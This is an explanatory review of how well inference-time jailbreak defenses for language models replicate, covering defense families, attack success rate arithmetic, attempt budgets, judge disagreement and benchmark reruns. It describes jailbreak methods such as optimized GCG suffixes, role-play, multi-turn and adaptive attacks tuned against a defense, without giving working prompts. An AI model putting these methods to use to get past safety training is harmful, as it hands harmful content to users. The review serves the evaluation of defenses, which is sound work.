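# Do Inference-Time Jailbreak Defenses Hold Up on New Models, Attacks and Harms?

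## What is an inference-time jailbreak defense, and what counts as replicating one?

An inference-time jailbreak defense is a safeguard that works while a language model is in use, without changing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. It aims to stop users from getting harmful answers that the model would normally refuse. Researchers have published dozens of such defenses since 2023, from simple filters to systems that prompt the model to check itself, and their papers tend to report that the defenses eliminate nearly all harmful answers. Whether those results hold on another model, against other attacks or for other harms is a question of replication, and answering it clearly requires knowing what the original experiment measured.

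### How a model learns to refuse, and how a jailbreak gets around it

Developers first train a chat model on a large amount of internet text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). This stage doesn't specifically teach the model to refuse requests, which it learns to do in later training. According to a taxonomy of attacks on AI from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of ideal answers, collect human comparisons between answers, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then use reinforcement learning to make the chat model more likely to produce answers that score well. If the people comparing answers prefer a refusal to a recipe for explosives, the model becomes more likely to refuse.

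This produces a tendency rather than a firm rule, and the tendency can be traced inside the network. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that one learned direction in the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) controlled refusal, while a random direction of the same size did not.

NIST gives two reasons why safety training fails. First, models are also trained to follow instructions, and an attacker can exploit the conflict between following instructions and refusing. Second, a model can interpret requests in unusual forms that its safety training examples didn't cover, so it may not refuse them.

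A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation with which a user exploits such gaps to get harmful content that the model was trained to refuse. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who turns a harmful request $P_{harm}$ into a disguised prompt $P_j = T(P_{harm})$ and succeeds if a judge decides that the model's response fulfills $P_{harm}$. The judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, checks the response against the original request because the disguised prompt may no longer resemble it. Attackers may write the disguise by hand, generate it with a second language model or an automated search, or spread the request over many turns of conversation. A black-box attacker sees only the model's replies, while a white-box attacker has the weights.

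People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, but they are different problems. Here, prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's intent. The user is often the victim of such an injection, whereas *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the attacker in a jailbreak is typically the user.

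Other researchers distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections differently. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism, the overriding of trusted instructions, and they count text that the user types as a possible injection. Under these definitions, tricking a support bot into recommending a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak. If a role-play prompt extracts forbidden content from a bare model, that is only a jailbreak, because there are no application instructions to override. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, treat jailbreaks as one form of prompt injection. A defense's label is therefore an unreliable guide to what it does. A filter that detects commands inside documents has a different job from one that detects requests for harmful content, so a good score on one task is weak evidence of a good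 score on the other.

### One request through a defended system

Suppose a user sends a jailbreak prompt to a chat service that runs every family of defense at once, though real services run only some of them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how developers layer safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage.

The prompt first passes through a filter. One of the simplest filters computes perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, and blocks any prompt above a threshold. This catches attacks that contain strings of gibberish. A guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, can also filter prompts at this stage, based on their meaning.

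If the prompt passes, a rewriter may paraphrase it or split its words into tokens differently, to try to break the attack while keeping the prompt's meaning. SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses a related idea. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and runs every copy through the model. It then takes a majority vote on whether the responses amount to a jailbreak and returns one response that agrees with the vote. The families of defenses overlap. For example, *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) classifies SmoothLLM as an output-stage defense because the vote is over responses.

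The service may also wrap the request in a safety prompt, an instruction that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK* that the effect of such prompts depends heavily on their exact wording.

Defenses with access to the model's internals can act while the model runs. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations and flags patterns typical of an attack. Steering changes the activations to shift the model's behavior, for instance toward refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* combines the two by steering only when a detector is triggered, so the model runs unchanged on other requests.

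After the model answers, a self-check prompts a language model, often the same one, to judge whether the request or the answer is harmful. An output filter is then the last check, and can be anything from a keyword list to a guard model that reads the prompt and the answer together. If the filter flags the answer, the user gets a stock refusal. Output checks can catch attacks that prompt filters miss, since a harmful answer may be obvious even when the prompt was well disguised, but they have to wait for the answer. NIST also warns that detectors can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

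| Family | Acts on | Needs model internals? | What may tie it to its first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Incoming prompt | No | The attacks its designers tuned it on |
| Rewriting and perturbation | Incoming prompt | No | Attacks that break when the text changes |
| Safety prompt | Text around the prompt | No | How well the target model follows that wording |
| Guard model | Prompt, answer or both | No | Its training attacks and its list of harms |
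| Probe | Activations | Yes | One model's activations and one training set |
| Steering | Activations | Yes | One model's activations |
| Self-check | Request or answer | No | The checking model's own judgment |
| Output filter | Answer | No | Its keywords or its list of harms |

*GUARD-SLM* (2026) sorts these methods into those that act before, during and after generation. None of them modifies the model's parameters, which is much of their appeal. Fine-tuning a model to resist attacks has to be repeated for every new model, as Xu and colleagues point out, and outsiders cannot retrain a closed model at all. Inference-time defenses look more portable, though the table's last column lists reasons to doubt that they are.

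### Counting successes and false refusals

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. In its basic form, with $D$ the set of requests and $I(Q_d)$ equal to 1 if the judge finds that the attempt on request $d$ succeeded and 0 otherwise,

$$ASR = \frac{\sum_{d} I(Q_d)}{|D|}.$$

Suppose developers test a model on 100 harmful requests, each disguised with a jailbreak and tried once. The model answers 60, so its ASR is 60%. The developers then add a guard model in front. The guard blocks 70 of the prompts, and the model refuses 25 of the remaining 30, so they report that the ASR fell to 5%. That figure is correct for the guard and the model together. An attack succeeds only if both fail, which is why Wang and colleagues separately count the attacks that get past the guard. With the same guard in front of a model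 that refuses nothing, the ASR would be 30%.

In a typical headline claim, Robey and colleagues reported in 2023 that SmoothLLM cut the success rate of the GCG attack from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. GCG appends a machine-optimized string to the request. Vicuna and Llama 2 are open models, far weaker than those of late 2026.

An ASR means little on its own, because a system that never answers has an ASR of zero. Robey and colleagues note that if their own method's random edits changed every character, they would destroy the question along with the attack. Papers therefore also need to report the false-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the defended model blocks or refuses. Even a small rate matters because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a defense with a 5% false-refusal rate turns away about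 50 harmless requests for every attack.

The refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests are tested. Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench consist of safe questions that sound dangerous, which are a much harder test for a defense than everyday chat. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial as well as full refusals and attributes the rate to the interaction of defense and model, so a rate measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for another. A defense can also make answers worse without refusing. One that rewrites prompts may garble a harmless question, which is why Luo and Han also score the quality of answers to normal instructions.

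### Reproduction, replication and transfer

Researchers can retest a published defense in three ways. A reproduction reruns the published test with the same method, models and data. For SmoothLLM, that means using the released code, the same Vicuna model and the same attack strings. A replication tests the same claim with independent code, data or models, such as a new implementation and new attack strings. A test of defense transfer measures how far the effect persists on a model, attack suite or harm list that the designers did not use to develop the defense.

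These terms roughly follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which calls the last idea generalizability. That report also cautions that a replication may not clearly succeed or fail. For example, if a second team found that SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% to 15%, it would confirm that the defense works but cast doubt on the size of the effect originally reported.

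Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, set a stricter condition. A study replicates a claim only if success would raise confidence in the claim and failure would lower it. If failure would only show that the claim applies less widely, the study is a test of generalizability. Their example is Otto Loewi's experiment on frog hearts, which showed that nerves signal chemically. Loewi and others then failed to repeat it because the original frogs were winter frogs, and the effect is much harder to demonstrate in summer frogs.

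Whether a test on a newer language model counts as a replication depends on what the paper claimed. Robey and colleagues call SmoothLLM compatible with any language model, but they mean that it needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. They don't claim that it will reduce attack success by a particular amount on every model. A disappointing result on a new model would therefore contradict what a hopeful reader inferred from the paper more than what it states. Nosek and Errington want researchers to decide whether a test counts as a replication before seeing the results, since afterward it is tempting to call every failure a non-replication.

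### Four things a replication can change

Hong and colleagues treat every measured ASR as a property of the whole configuration: target model, attack, defense, sample of requests and judge. Researchers can keep the defense fixed and vary the rest. Changing the judge affects only how they score the answers, but four other changes alter the defense's task.

If a defense fails on a new target model, that suggests the original reduction in attack success depended on some feature of the first model, such as its own refusals, its obedience to a safety prompt or its skill at judging its own answers. For probes and steering, it also matters whether the replication reused the original probe or steering vector or only the method for producing it. Refitting a probe on the new model tests the method, but not whether the original probe still works.

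*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) is well designed to answer this question. Its defense is a short example exchange, an attack followed by a refusal, placed before the user's real prompt. The researchers tried 220 such exchanges on each development model against 99 attacks and kept the one with the lowest attack success rate. They then tested it on other target models with 550 attacks. They also tested five randomly chosen exchanges. Comparing the two shows whether the benefit of selection carried over or any example of a refusal would have worked as well.

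Attacks may also fail to transfer to a new model, which can make a defense look better than it is. An attack transfers if it works on models other than the one it was developed on. Suppose strings optimized on model A succeed 90% of the time on A, but only 4% of the time on an undefended model B. If they succeed 1% of the time on B with the defense, most of the drop from 90% to 1% comes from the attack's failure to transfer, and only a test of B without the defense would reveal this. Hong and colleagues note that a low ASR can also mean that the model was unable to carry out the disguised request, which isn't evidence that any safety measure worked.

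If a defense fails on a new **attack suite**, it probably detects a feature of the old attacks rather than harmful intent. Perplexity filters, for example, flag unreadable strings, so they miss jailbreaks written in fluent English. The original result may still be sound, but it measures protection against one class of attack, and the paper's title should have specified that class.

Every benchmark and guard model has a **harm taxonomy**, a list of the categories it treats as unsafe. If a guard blocks weapons requests but allows dangerous medical advice, it may have failed to generalize to medical harms. It may also be applying its own taxonomy correctly, if that taxonomy permits what the new benchmark forbids. Making the guard more robust would not fix this difference in policy. To tell the two cases apart, evaluators can ask whether a careful person applying the guard's taxonomy would have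 blocked the request.

**The attacker's knowledge.** A static attack suite is a fixed collection of attacks assembled without reference to the defense under test, while an adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to that defense. A static test estimates how well a defense handles attacks already in circulation, and an adaptive test estimates what an attacker who knows about the defense can get with a certain level of access and repeated attempts. A defense can do well on the static test and fail the adaptive one with both results correct. In that case its protection depended on attackers not reacting to it, and they are likely to react to any defense in wide use.

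There is some evidence that fixed collections of attacks miss what live attackers do. Damianakis and Psounis compared common prompt injection benchmarks with submissions to a competition where entrants could adapt their attacks, and found that entrants favored techniques the benchmarks underrepresent.

Robey and colleagues call the adaptive attack the gold standard, but its successes are easier to interpret than its failures. A successful attack shows that at least this much harmful content is obtainable with the same access and budget, while a failed one may only have been weak. SmoothLLM's random edits and voting block the usual gradient search, so its designers optimized their adaptive attack against an approximation of the defense and then tried the results on the real one. When such an attack fails, the defense may be strong or the approximation may be bad. NIST makes the general point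 that evaluations can underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck would find. Static suites at least produce comparable scores, because every defense faces the same tests. Adaptive attacks are tailored to each defense, so two defenses with the same adaptive score may have faced very different amounts of effort.

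## Can published attacks and defenses be rerun as described?

Before testing a defense on new models and attacks, researchers should check that they can reproduce the original result. Published attack results can usually be reproduced. When one team rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks, the new success rates differed from the published ones by about 6 percentage points on average. There is much less evidence for defenses, because that project has not yet covered them and others have rebuilt defenses without comparing their results to the original ones.

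### What a rerun has to specify

Rerunning an attack or defense requires code, which most authors release. Xu and colleagues' survey lists public code for 28 of 34 attacks and 16 of 20 defenses. But code alone rarely specifies everything that affects the result.

| What must match | What can happen if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Code | The new team guesses at retries, default settings and output formats |
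| Model version | A hosted model changes or disappears |
| Chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's) | The model sees text unlike its safety training and may refuse less |
| System prompt | Extra safety instructions lower attack success before the defense does anything |
| Thresholds | A looser filter misses attacks, and a stricter one blocks harmless requests |
| Calibration data (the examples used to set a threshold or fit a probe) | The same method produces a different filter |
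| Attack budget | More attempts produce more successes |
| Helper models | A weaker model writes worse attacks or makes worse safety checks |
| Judge | The same answers receive a different success rate |

Allowing more attempts per request can greatly raise an attack's success rate (ASR), even if the attack itself doesn't change. If each attempt independently succeeds 10% of the time, the ASR is 10% with one attempt per request and $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, with twenty. Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts to interpret a reported ASR.

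Model versions are a practical problem even for open models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) selected ten open-weight models for a benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. They could finish testing only eight because the hosting service changed its offering shortly after the selection.

They also could not reproduce some attacks' published success rates, partly because researchers define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a substantive attempt, and some require an answer that serves the harmful goal. An attack that produces many vague answers would score much higher under the first definition than under the third.

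### Turning attack papers into working code

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic check of published attacks. Its AI agents turn a paper into a runnable attack in 28 minutes on average. One agent reads the paper, and the authors' code if there is any, and writes a detailed plan. A second agent writes the program, and a third compares it with the plan line by line and sends it back if anything is missing or different. The system then runs the attack on the same target model and requests as the original paper, with the same settings where the paper gives them.

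This falls between a reproduction and a replication, since the code is new but the rest of the test is meant to match the original. The match isn't always exact; for example, Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge where three of the original papers relied on human judges. Most of the target models were versions of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far behind the models of late 2026.

Of the 30 rebuilt attacks, 18 came within 5 percentage points of the published rate and 6 missed by more than 10. Four of those six scored too high. The largest overshoot was 88% against a published 68%, and the largest undershoot was 56% against a published 72%. On average the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 points above the published rates, but this average makes them look closer than they were because overshoots and undershoots cancel out.

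The procedure also favored high scores. If an attack fell more than 10 points short, a more capable agent got one chance to repair it. This helped five of the six attacks that qualified, and the average shortfall in that group shrank from 16.2 points to 7.6. Attacks that scored too high got no similar correction. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to include strong attacks, but it makes the near-zero average weak evidence about whether the original papers over- or understated their results.

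The repair helped every attack except ISA, which rephrases requests. Its logic already matched the authors' code. Fang and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap came from details that few papers describe, such as message formatting and the default limit on answer length.

They also tested how much the original code matters by rebuilding five attacks with and without it. The average ASR was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The code added only about 5 points for two simple attacks, but 48.6 points for GTA, a multi-turn attack with many supporting components. The five included the attacks with the largest overshoots, so the code probably helps less for a typical attack. Still, someone who rebuilt GTA from its paper could easily conclude that it works about half as well as it does.

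### Thirty attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025, with no added defense. They took requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, and used GPT-4o as the judge throughout. GPT-3.5-Turbo had an average ASR of 78.8%, and every attack reached at least 50% on it. GPT-4o averaged 74.5%.

Success rates varied much more between attacks on the stronger models. On GPT-5.1, the average was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average was only 9.1% and half of the attacks never succeeded, but one succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%. The attack that reached 94% on GPT-5.1 had a success rate of 0% on GPT-OSS-120B and 100% on Qwen3-14B.

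The most successful type of attack varied by model. Attacks that refine their prompts using the target's replies had the highest average success rate across the ten models. But on GPT-5.1, they succeeded 26.8% of the time, while attacks that try many random variants succeeded 50.9% of the time.

The choice of attacks can therefore decide the result of a defense test in advance. Fifteen of the 30 attacks never succeed on GPT-OSS-120B, so a defense tested only against those would have a perfect record even if it did nothing. Leaving out the two strongest attacks would lower the model's average ASR from 9.1% to about 5%. Each attack ran with the settings from its original paper, often chosen for an older model, and might do better if tuned to GPT-OSS-120B, so an ASR of zero doesn't prove that the model is immune to that attack.

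### How MLCommons built its benchmark

Maple and colleagues tuned their attacks, but not to each target. For each attack, they collected the documented configurations and tried a range of them on about 15 development prompts, which they kept out of the final test. They ran these prompts on three models, had people and language models judge the answers, and kept the configurations with the highest success rates. This guards against testing an attack at a needlessly weak setting.

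The final benchmark sends each of 264 harmful requests to the target model both plainly and in disguised form. Sometimes an attack garbles a request or leaves the disguise incomplete. Counting the resulting harmless answer as a success for the model would overstate its robustness, so Maple and colleagues replaced such prompts with valid ones from a different attack in the same category. This keeps the categories full, but an attack that often produces invalid prompts is partly replaced by a more reliable one.

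They also tried to keep the models that helped make the attacks out of the test, since attacks tuned on a model may be unusually effective against it. One overlap slipped through. Qwen2.5-7B helped generate the prompts for one attack and was also among the eight tested models. Maple and colleagues noticed this after running the tests, kept the results and calculated how much difference the attack could make. It supplied about one-eleventh of the attack prompts. If $R$ is the share of all attack prompts that got harmful answers from Qwen, the worst case is that every prompt from the suspect attack succeeded. Removing them would then leave

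$$\frac{R - 1/11}{10/11} = R - \frac{1-R}{10}.$$

If $R$ is 40%, for example, the rate could fall by at most 6 points, to 34%. Maple and colleagues conclude that removing the attack wouldn't change Qwen's grade. But this limit covers only the attack that Qwen helped write. Qwen was also one of the three models used to choose configurations for the other attacks, and the calculation doesn't account for any advantage those attacks gained from that.

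Maple and colleagues expect older attacks to do worse on newer models than the original papers reported. Some of the attacks are several years old, and the models they originally beat may have been easier to jailbreak. Others were optimized against one model or model family and don't transfer well to other models. Three of the five larger models gave fewer harmful answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. The results don't show whether these models recognized the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or gave harmful answers that the automated judge failed to decode.

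MLCommons withholds the benchmark's prompts, its code and even the names of the attacks to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on the test. Authorized reviewers can see the evidence, but nobody else can rerun the benchmark or easily investigate it.

### What the shared testbeds hold fixed

Other projects publish their materials. JailbreakBench, as Maple and colleagues describe it, fixes a set of harmful behaviors, the assumptions about the attacker and the evaluation settings, and requires researchers to release their attack prompts. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reuses JailbreakBench's requests to test combinations of attacks and defenses on 49 models. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers the largest collection of defenses, including some that retrain the model. Security Cube, the testbed of Xu and colleagues, covers fewer methods but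 records more about each, such as its cost and stability across repeated runs.

| Testbed | Harmful requests | Attacks and defenses | Also held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | Open to submissions | Attacker's access, evaluation settings |
| PandaGuard | The same 100 | 19 attacks, 12 defenses | One helper model for all attacks and defenses |
| TeleAI-Safety | 342 | 19 attacks, 29 defenses | Safety and utility metrics |
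| Security Cube | 200, from the HarmBench collection | 13 attacks, 5 defenses | Temperature (randomness of answers), a 20-turn limit |

Holding these things constant makes results comparable within a testbed but not between testbeds. The average ASR on undefended GPT-4o is below 3% in PandaGuard but 74.5% in Jailbreak Foundry. The two projects used different attacks and requests. PandaGuard also counts only answers that get the judge's top score of 10, and it uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write the prompts for every attack that needs a helper model. No one has measured how much each difference contributes to the gap. As a result, a defense for GPT-4o could lower the ASR by less than 3 points in PandaGuard and by more than 70 in Jailbreak Foundry.

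Shen and colleagues used a single helper model so that differences in the results would reflect the methods and not the helper, but this may handicap methods designed around a stronger one. They found that defenses typically cut the ASR by a third to a half, far less than the near-total reductions reported in many of the original papers. The smaller reductions don't show that the original results were wrong, because the attacks, target models and helper all differ from the ones used in those papers.

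Security Cube keeps each attack's original parameters, and its tests show that a defense's effect can depend heavily on the target model. Xu and colleagues measure the relative reduction in attack success, $(\alpha - \alpha_d)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the ASR without the defense and $\alpha_d$ the ASR with it. Averaged over the 13 attacks, the reduction from a safety prompt called SelfReminder was 91% on Llama 3 8B but only 31% on Mistral 7B. They attribute the difference to Mistral's weaker safety training, which gives the prompt less to reinforce.

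That measure depends heavily on getting $\alpha$ right, but two of the paper's tables give different undefended success rates for the same attack on Mistral, 23% and 46%, both on HarmBench requests. If a defense lowered the rate to 11.5%, the reduction would be 50% by the first figure and 75% by the second.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether newer models look safer only because they were trained on HarmBench. They fine-tuned two older models on it and found that both became more robust on HarmBench and on a new set of requests, though still less robust than the best newer models. But all 13 figures for one fine-tuned model on the new requests are identical to those for the other on HarmBench. This is probably a copying error, and it makes the result on the new requests hard to trust without the raw logs.

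### Weak copies of attacks and defenses

A badly rebuilt attack makes a defense look stronger than it is. When Fang and colleagues switched the planning model in their system to Kimi K2.5, the success rate of the rebuilt GTA attack fell from 100% to 46% with no defense added. If researchers had tested a useless defense against that copy and compared the result with the published 100%, they would have credited the defense with a 54-point reduction.

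Testing the copied attack on the undefended model would expose that mistake. But a poor copy may also be easier to block than the original, so a filter that stops every prompt from the copy might stop few from the real attack.

A badly rebuilt defense can look weaker than the original. A wrong threshold may let attacks through, and a self-check may fail because a small helper model can't recognize a disguised request. Researchers who propose a new defense usually have to rebuild both the attacks they test it against and the older defenses they compare it with, and errors in either can favor the new defense. They have much less reason to look for a bug that makes a rival look bad than to fix one that makes their own method look bad.

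Shen and colleagues rebuilt their 12 defenses from the descriptions in the original papers and report no comparison with the published reductions. Their account of at least one defense raises doubts about the copy. They say that BackTranslation translates prompts across languages, but Chen and colleagues describe it as inferring harmful intent from the model's preliminary answer. The error may be only in the text, and the code may use the right method. If a rebuilt defense performs poorly and no one has checked the copy, readers can't tell from its score whether the defense or the copy is at fault.

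Rerunning the original code on the original model would be a much better test. If the published reduction still did not appear, the original result would be in doubt. Fang and colleagues did the closest equivalent for attacks and left defenses to future work. Until someone does the same for defenses, a disappointing score in a shared testbed is a reason to rerun the original experiment before concluding that it was wrong.

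## How much does the measured reduction vary when the defense stays the same?

The same defense on the same model can appear to cut attack success by 90% or by 60%, depending on how many attempts the attacker gets. The measured reduction also varies with the sample of requests, the random steps in the attack and the judge that scores the responses. Researchers need to know how large these variations are before they treat a smaller reduction in a rerun as evidence against a defense.

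### Attempts and attack variants

If request $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, the expected ASR over $n$ requests, with one attempt each, is the average of those probabilities:

$$ASR_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} p_i.$$

If the attacker gets $N$ independent attempts at each request and needs only one to work, the expected ASR becomes

$$ASR_N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right].$$

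A 10% chance of success per attempt becomes about 65% over ten attempts. Extra attempts also change how effective a defense looks. Suppose a defense cuts the chance of success per attempt from 50% to 5%, a 90% reduction. Over ten attempts, the ASR falls from 99.9% to 40%, a reduction of only 60%.

The average chance of success on one attempt doesn't alone determine the success rate over repeated attempts. If 10 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 90 never do, the ASR is 10% after one attempt and still 10% after ten. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled 49 answers from Llama 2 to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings that control the randomness of the output. The one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose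 with randomness, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Attackers can also vary the attack itself, for example by changing its template or the number of conversation turns. Papers often report only one version. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes two additional measures, which it tests with two families of attacks on three open models. The first is how far the best variant's ASR lies from the average over all variants. The second, union coverage, is the share of requests that at least one variant breaks. With $I_{i,v}$ equal to 1 if variant $v$ gets an unsafe answer to request $i$, and 0 otherwise,

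$$UC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{v} I_{i,v}.$$

Suppose three variants succeed on 30, 20 and 10 requests out of 100. The best ASR is 30% and the average is 20%, while union coverage could be from 30% to 60%, depending on how much the successes overlap. A defense that blocked only the best variant would cut that variant's reported ASR from 30% to zero, but the other two could still succeed on up to 30 requests.

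### Sampling error

Jailbreak test sets are small, which makes measured attack success rates imprecise. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that most contain 100 to 500 harmful requests and that some papers use as few as 40. They calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

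Many defense papers report rates near zero, where the usual textbook interval breaks down. If no attack succeeds, that interval has a width of zero, as if the test had proved the defense perfect. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that act on the prompt, uses the Wilson interval to avoid this problem. If $k$ of $n$ attacks succeed, and with $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}.$$

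When no attack succeeds, the upper limit simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$. For 100 requests that is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%, so a defense that stops all 100 attacks could still let through about one in 27. Researchers would need about 380 requests with no successful attacks to get the upper limit below 1%. These limits apply only to new requests of the same kind as those in the test.

A reduction is less certain than either of the two rates it compares, since both contain sampling error. With 100 separate requests per group and rates near 50%, two ASRs have to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Researchers can detect smaller effects by testing the same requests with and without the defense and counting the outcomes that change. If 10 of 100 requests go from success to failure and none go the other way, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.002 on McNemar's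 test for paired results). If 25 go from success to failure and 15 go the other way, the net reduction is also 10 points, but p is about 0.15.

### Rerunning an identical test

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how much results change when researchers repeat a test. To answer their main question, whether defenses used together fail on the same attacks, they first had to know how well two runs of the same attack agree with no defense.

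Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, both open models from 2023. The safeguards were two filters based on text statistics, a guard model, two probes, a safety prompt and a perturbation method like SmoothLLM. The main attack was an automated search for prompts that would get the model to answer the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They ran the search three times against each safeguard and three times against the undefended model, with a different random seed each time.

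On undefended Vicuna, the attack succeeded about 74% of the time, and the average correlation between the outcomes of two runs was 0.62. A correlation of 1 would mean both runs succeeded on exactly the same requests. If each run succeeds on 74 of 100 requests, a correlation of 0.62 means about 15 requests change outcome between runs, half in each direction.

A defense that did nothing would therefore appear to stop about seven attacks that had worked without it. Researchers who rerun an attack only on the requests where it previously succeeded would credit the defense with a reduction of about 10%. To avoid this, they can test every request with and without the defense, or also rerun the undefended attack and count how many earlier successes now fail.

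The average correlation was only about 0.30 both on Llama-2 and on Vicuna with a second type of attack. Attacks succeeded much less often in these cases, on roughly 15% and 22% of requests respectively, so a few changed outcomes could move the correlation a lot. On Llama-2, the three pairs of runs gave correlations from 0.17 to 0.50. The first two runs gave the 0.50, which Alotaibi and Ahmed would have reported if they had stopped there.

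Most of the variation came from the attack's random search, not the judge. The judge, a language model, graded one set of Vicuna answers twice, and the two sets of verdicts had a correlation of 0.93. Each verdict was a majority vote, which makes grading more stable. Between single calls to the judge with identical input and its randomness set to zero, the verdict differed 4.7% of the time.

The target model added some variation too. Alotaibi and Ahmed used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so should give the same answer every time. When they reran 700 prompts, 6.3% of the answers differed. Models process prompts in batches, and the batch affects tiny rounding errors, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. Differing answers typically matched for about the first 450 characters.

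Such differences often don't change the conclusion. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), running JailbreakBench's models through a hosted service instead of locally changes the ASR by at most 1 to 3 points. The same work reports a much larger change for OpenAI's hosted GPT models, on which GCG's success rate fell to about 5% after JailbreakBench published its attack prompts, probably because of safety patches. Researchers who measured the undefended rate before the drop and the defended rate after it would have wrongly attributed the drop to their defense.

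Judges can also refuse to grade an answer. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, the judge declined to score 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second judge found 167 of those harmful. Counting all 240 as safe would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points in most conditions. This kind of error makes a defense look less effective than it is. Most answers that judges refuse to grade are harmful, and a defense that blocks nearly everything leaves few harmful answers, so the undefended ASR would be too low while the defended one stayed about right.

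### Judges compared with people

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, collected 330 answers that GPT-4o mini gave to jailbreaks, leaving out explicit refusals. They labeled an answer a success only if it understood the request and answered it completely, which 73 of them (22%) did. They then tested eight existing judging methods and their own, JailMeter, which extracts the relevant parts of an answer before judging them. The precision and recall they report imply very different ASRs for the same 330 answers:

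| Judging method | Agreement with human labels | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar's three criteria | 29% | 92% |
| Scoring prompt from the PastTense attack paper | 69% | 42% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 80% | 35% |
| JailMeter | 97% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT's scoring rubric | 81% | about 8% |
| Refusal keywords plus Llama Guard | 78% | 0% |

HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's rubric have almost the same accuracy, but one overstates attack success and the other understates it. The method in the last row detected none of the successful jailbreaks, yet it agreed with the labels 78% of the time because 78% of the answers were failed jailbreaks. Readers therefore can't judge how far to trust an ASR from accuracy alone.

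Some of the variation reflects different definitions of a successful attack rather than mistakes. JailbreakRadar counts partial and indirect help as success, while Huang and colleagues' labels exclude it. A defense that turned complete harmful answers into vague ones would do well under Huang and colleagues' definition but might show no reduction under JailbreakRadar's.

The model that applies the rubric also matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) retested six judging methods on the same 330 answers, using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for every method that needs a general-purpose language model. StrongREJECT's accuracy was 93%, compared with 81% when Huang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o mini. A paper's description of its judge is therefore incomplete if it names StrongREJECT but not the model used to run it.

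Mu also tested the methods on 400 other answers, including refusals. JADES, which breaks each harmful request into smaller questions, was the most accurate on both sets, at 92% and 95%. The JADES team created the set of 400, so JADES's lead on the other set is more convincing.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges can be much less accurate than these scores suggest. The four it tested were barely better than chance on average. The study collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests.

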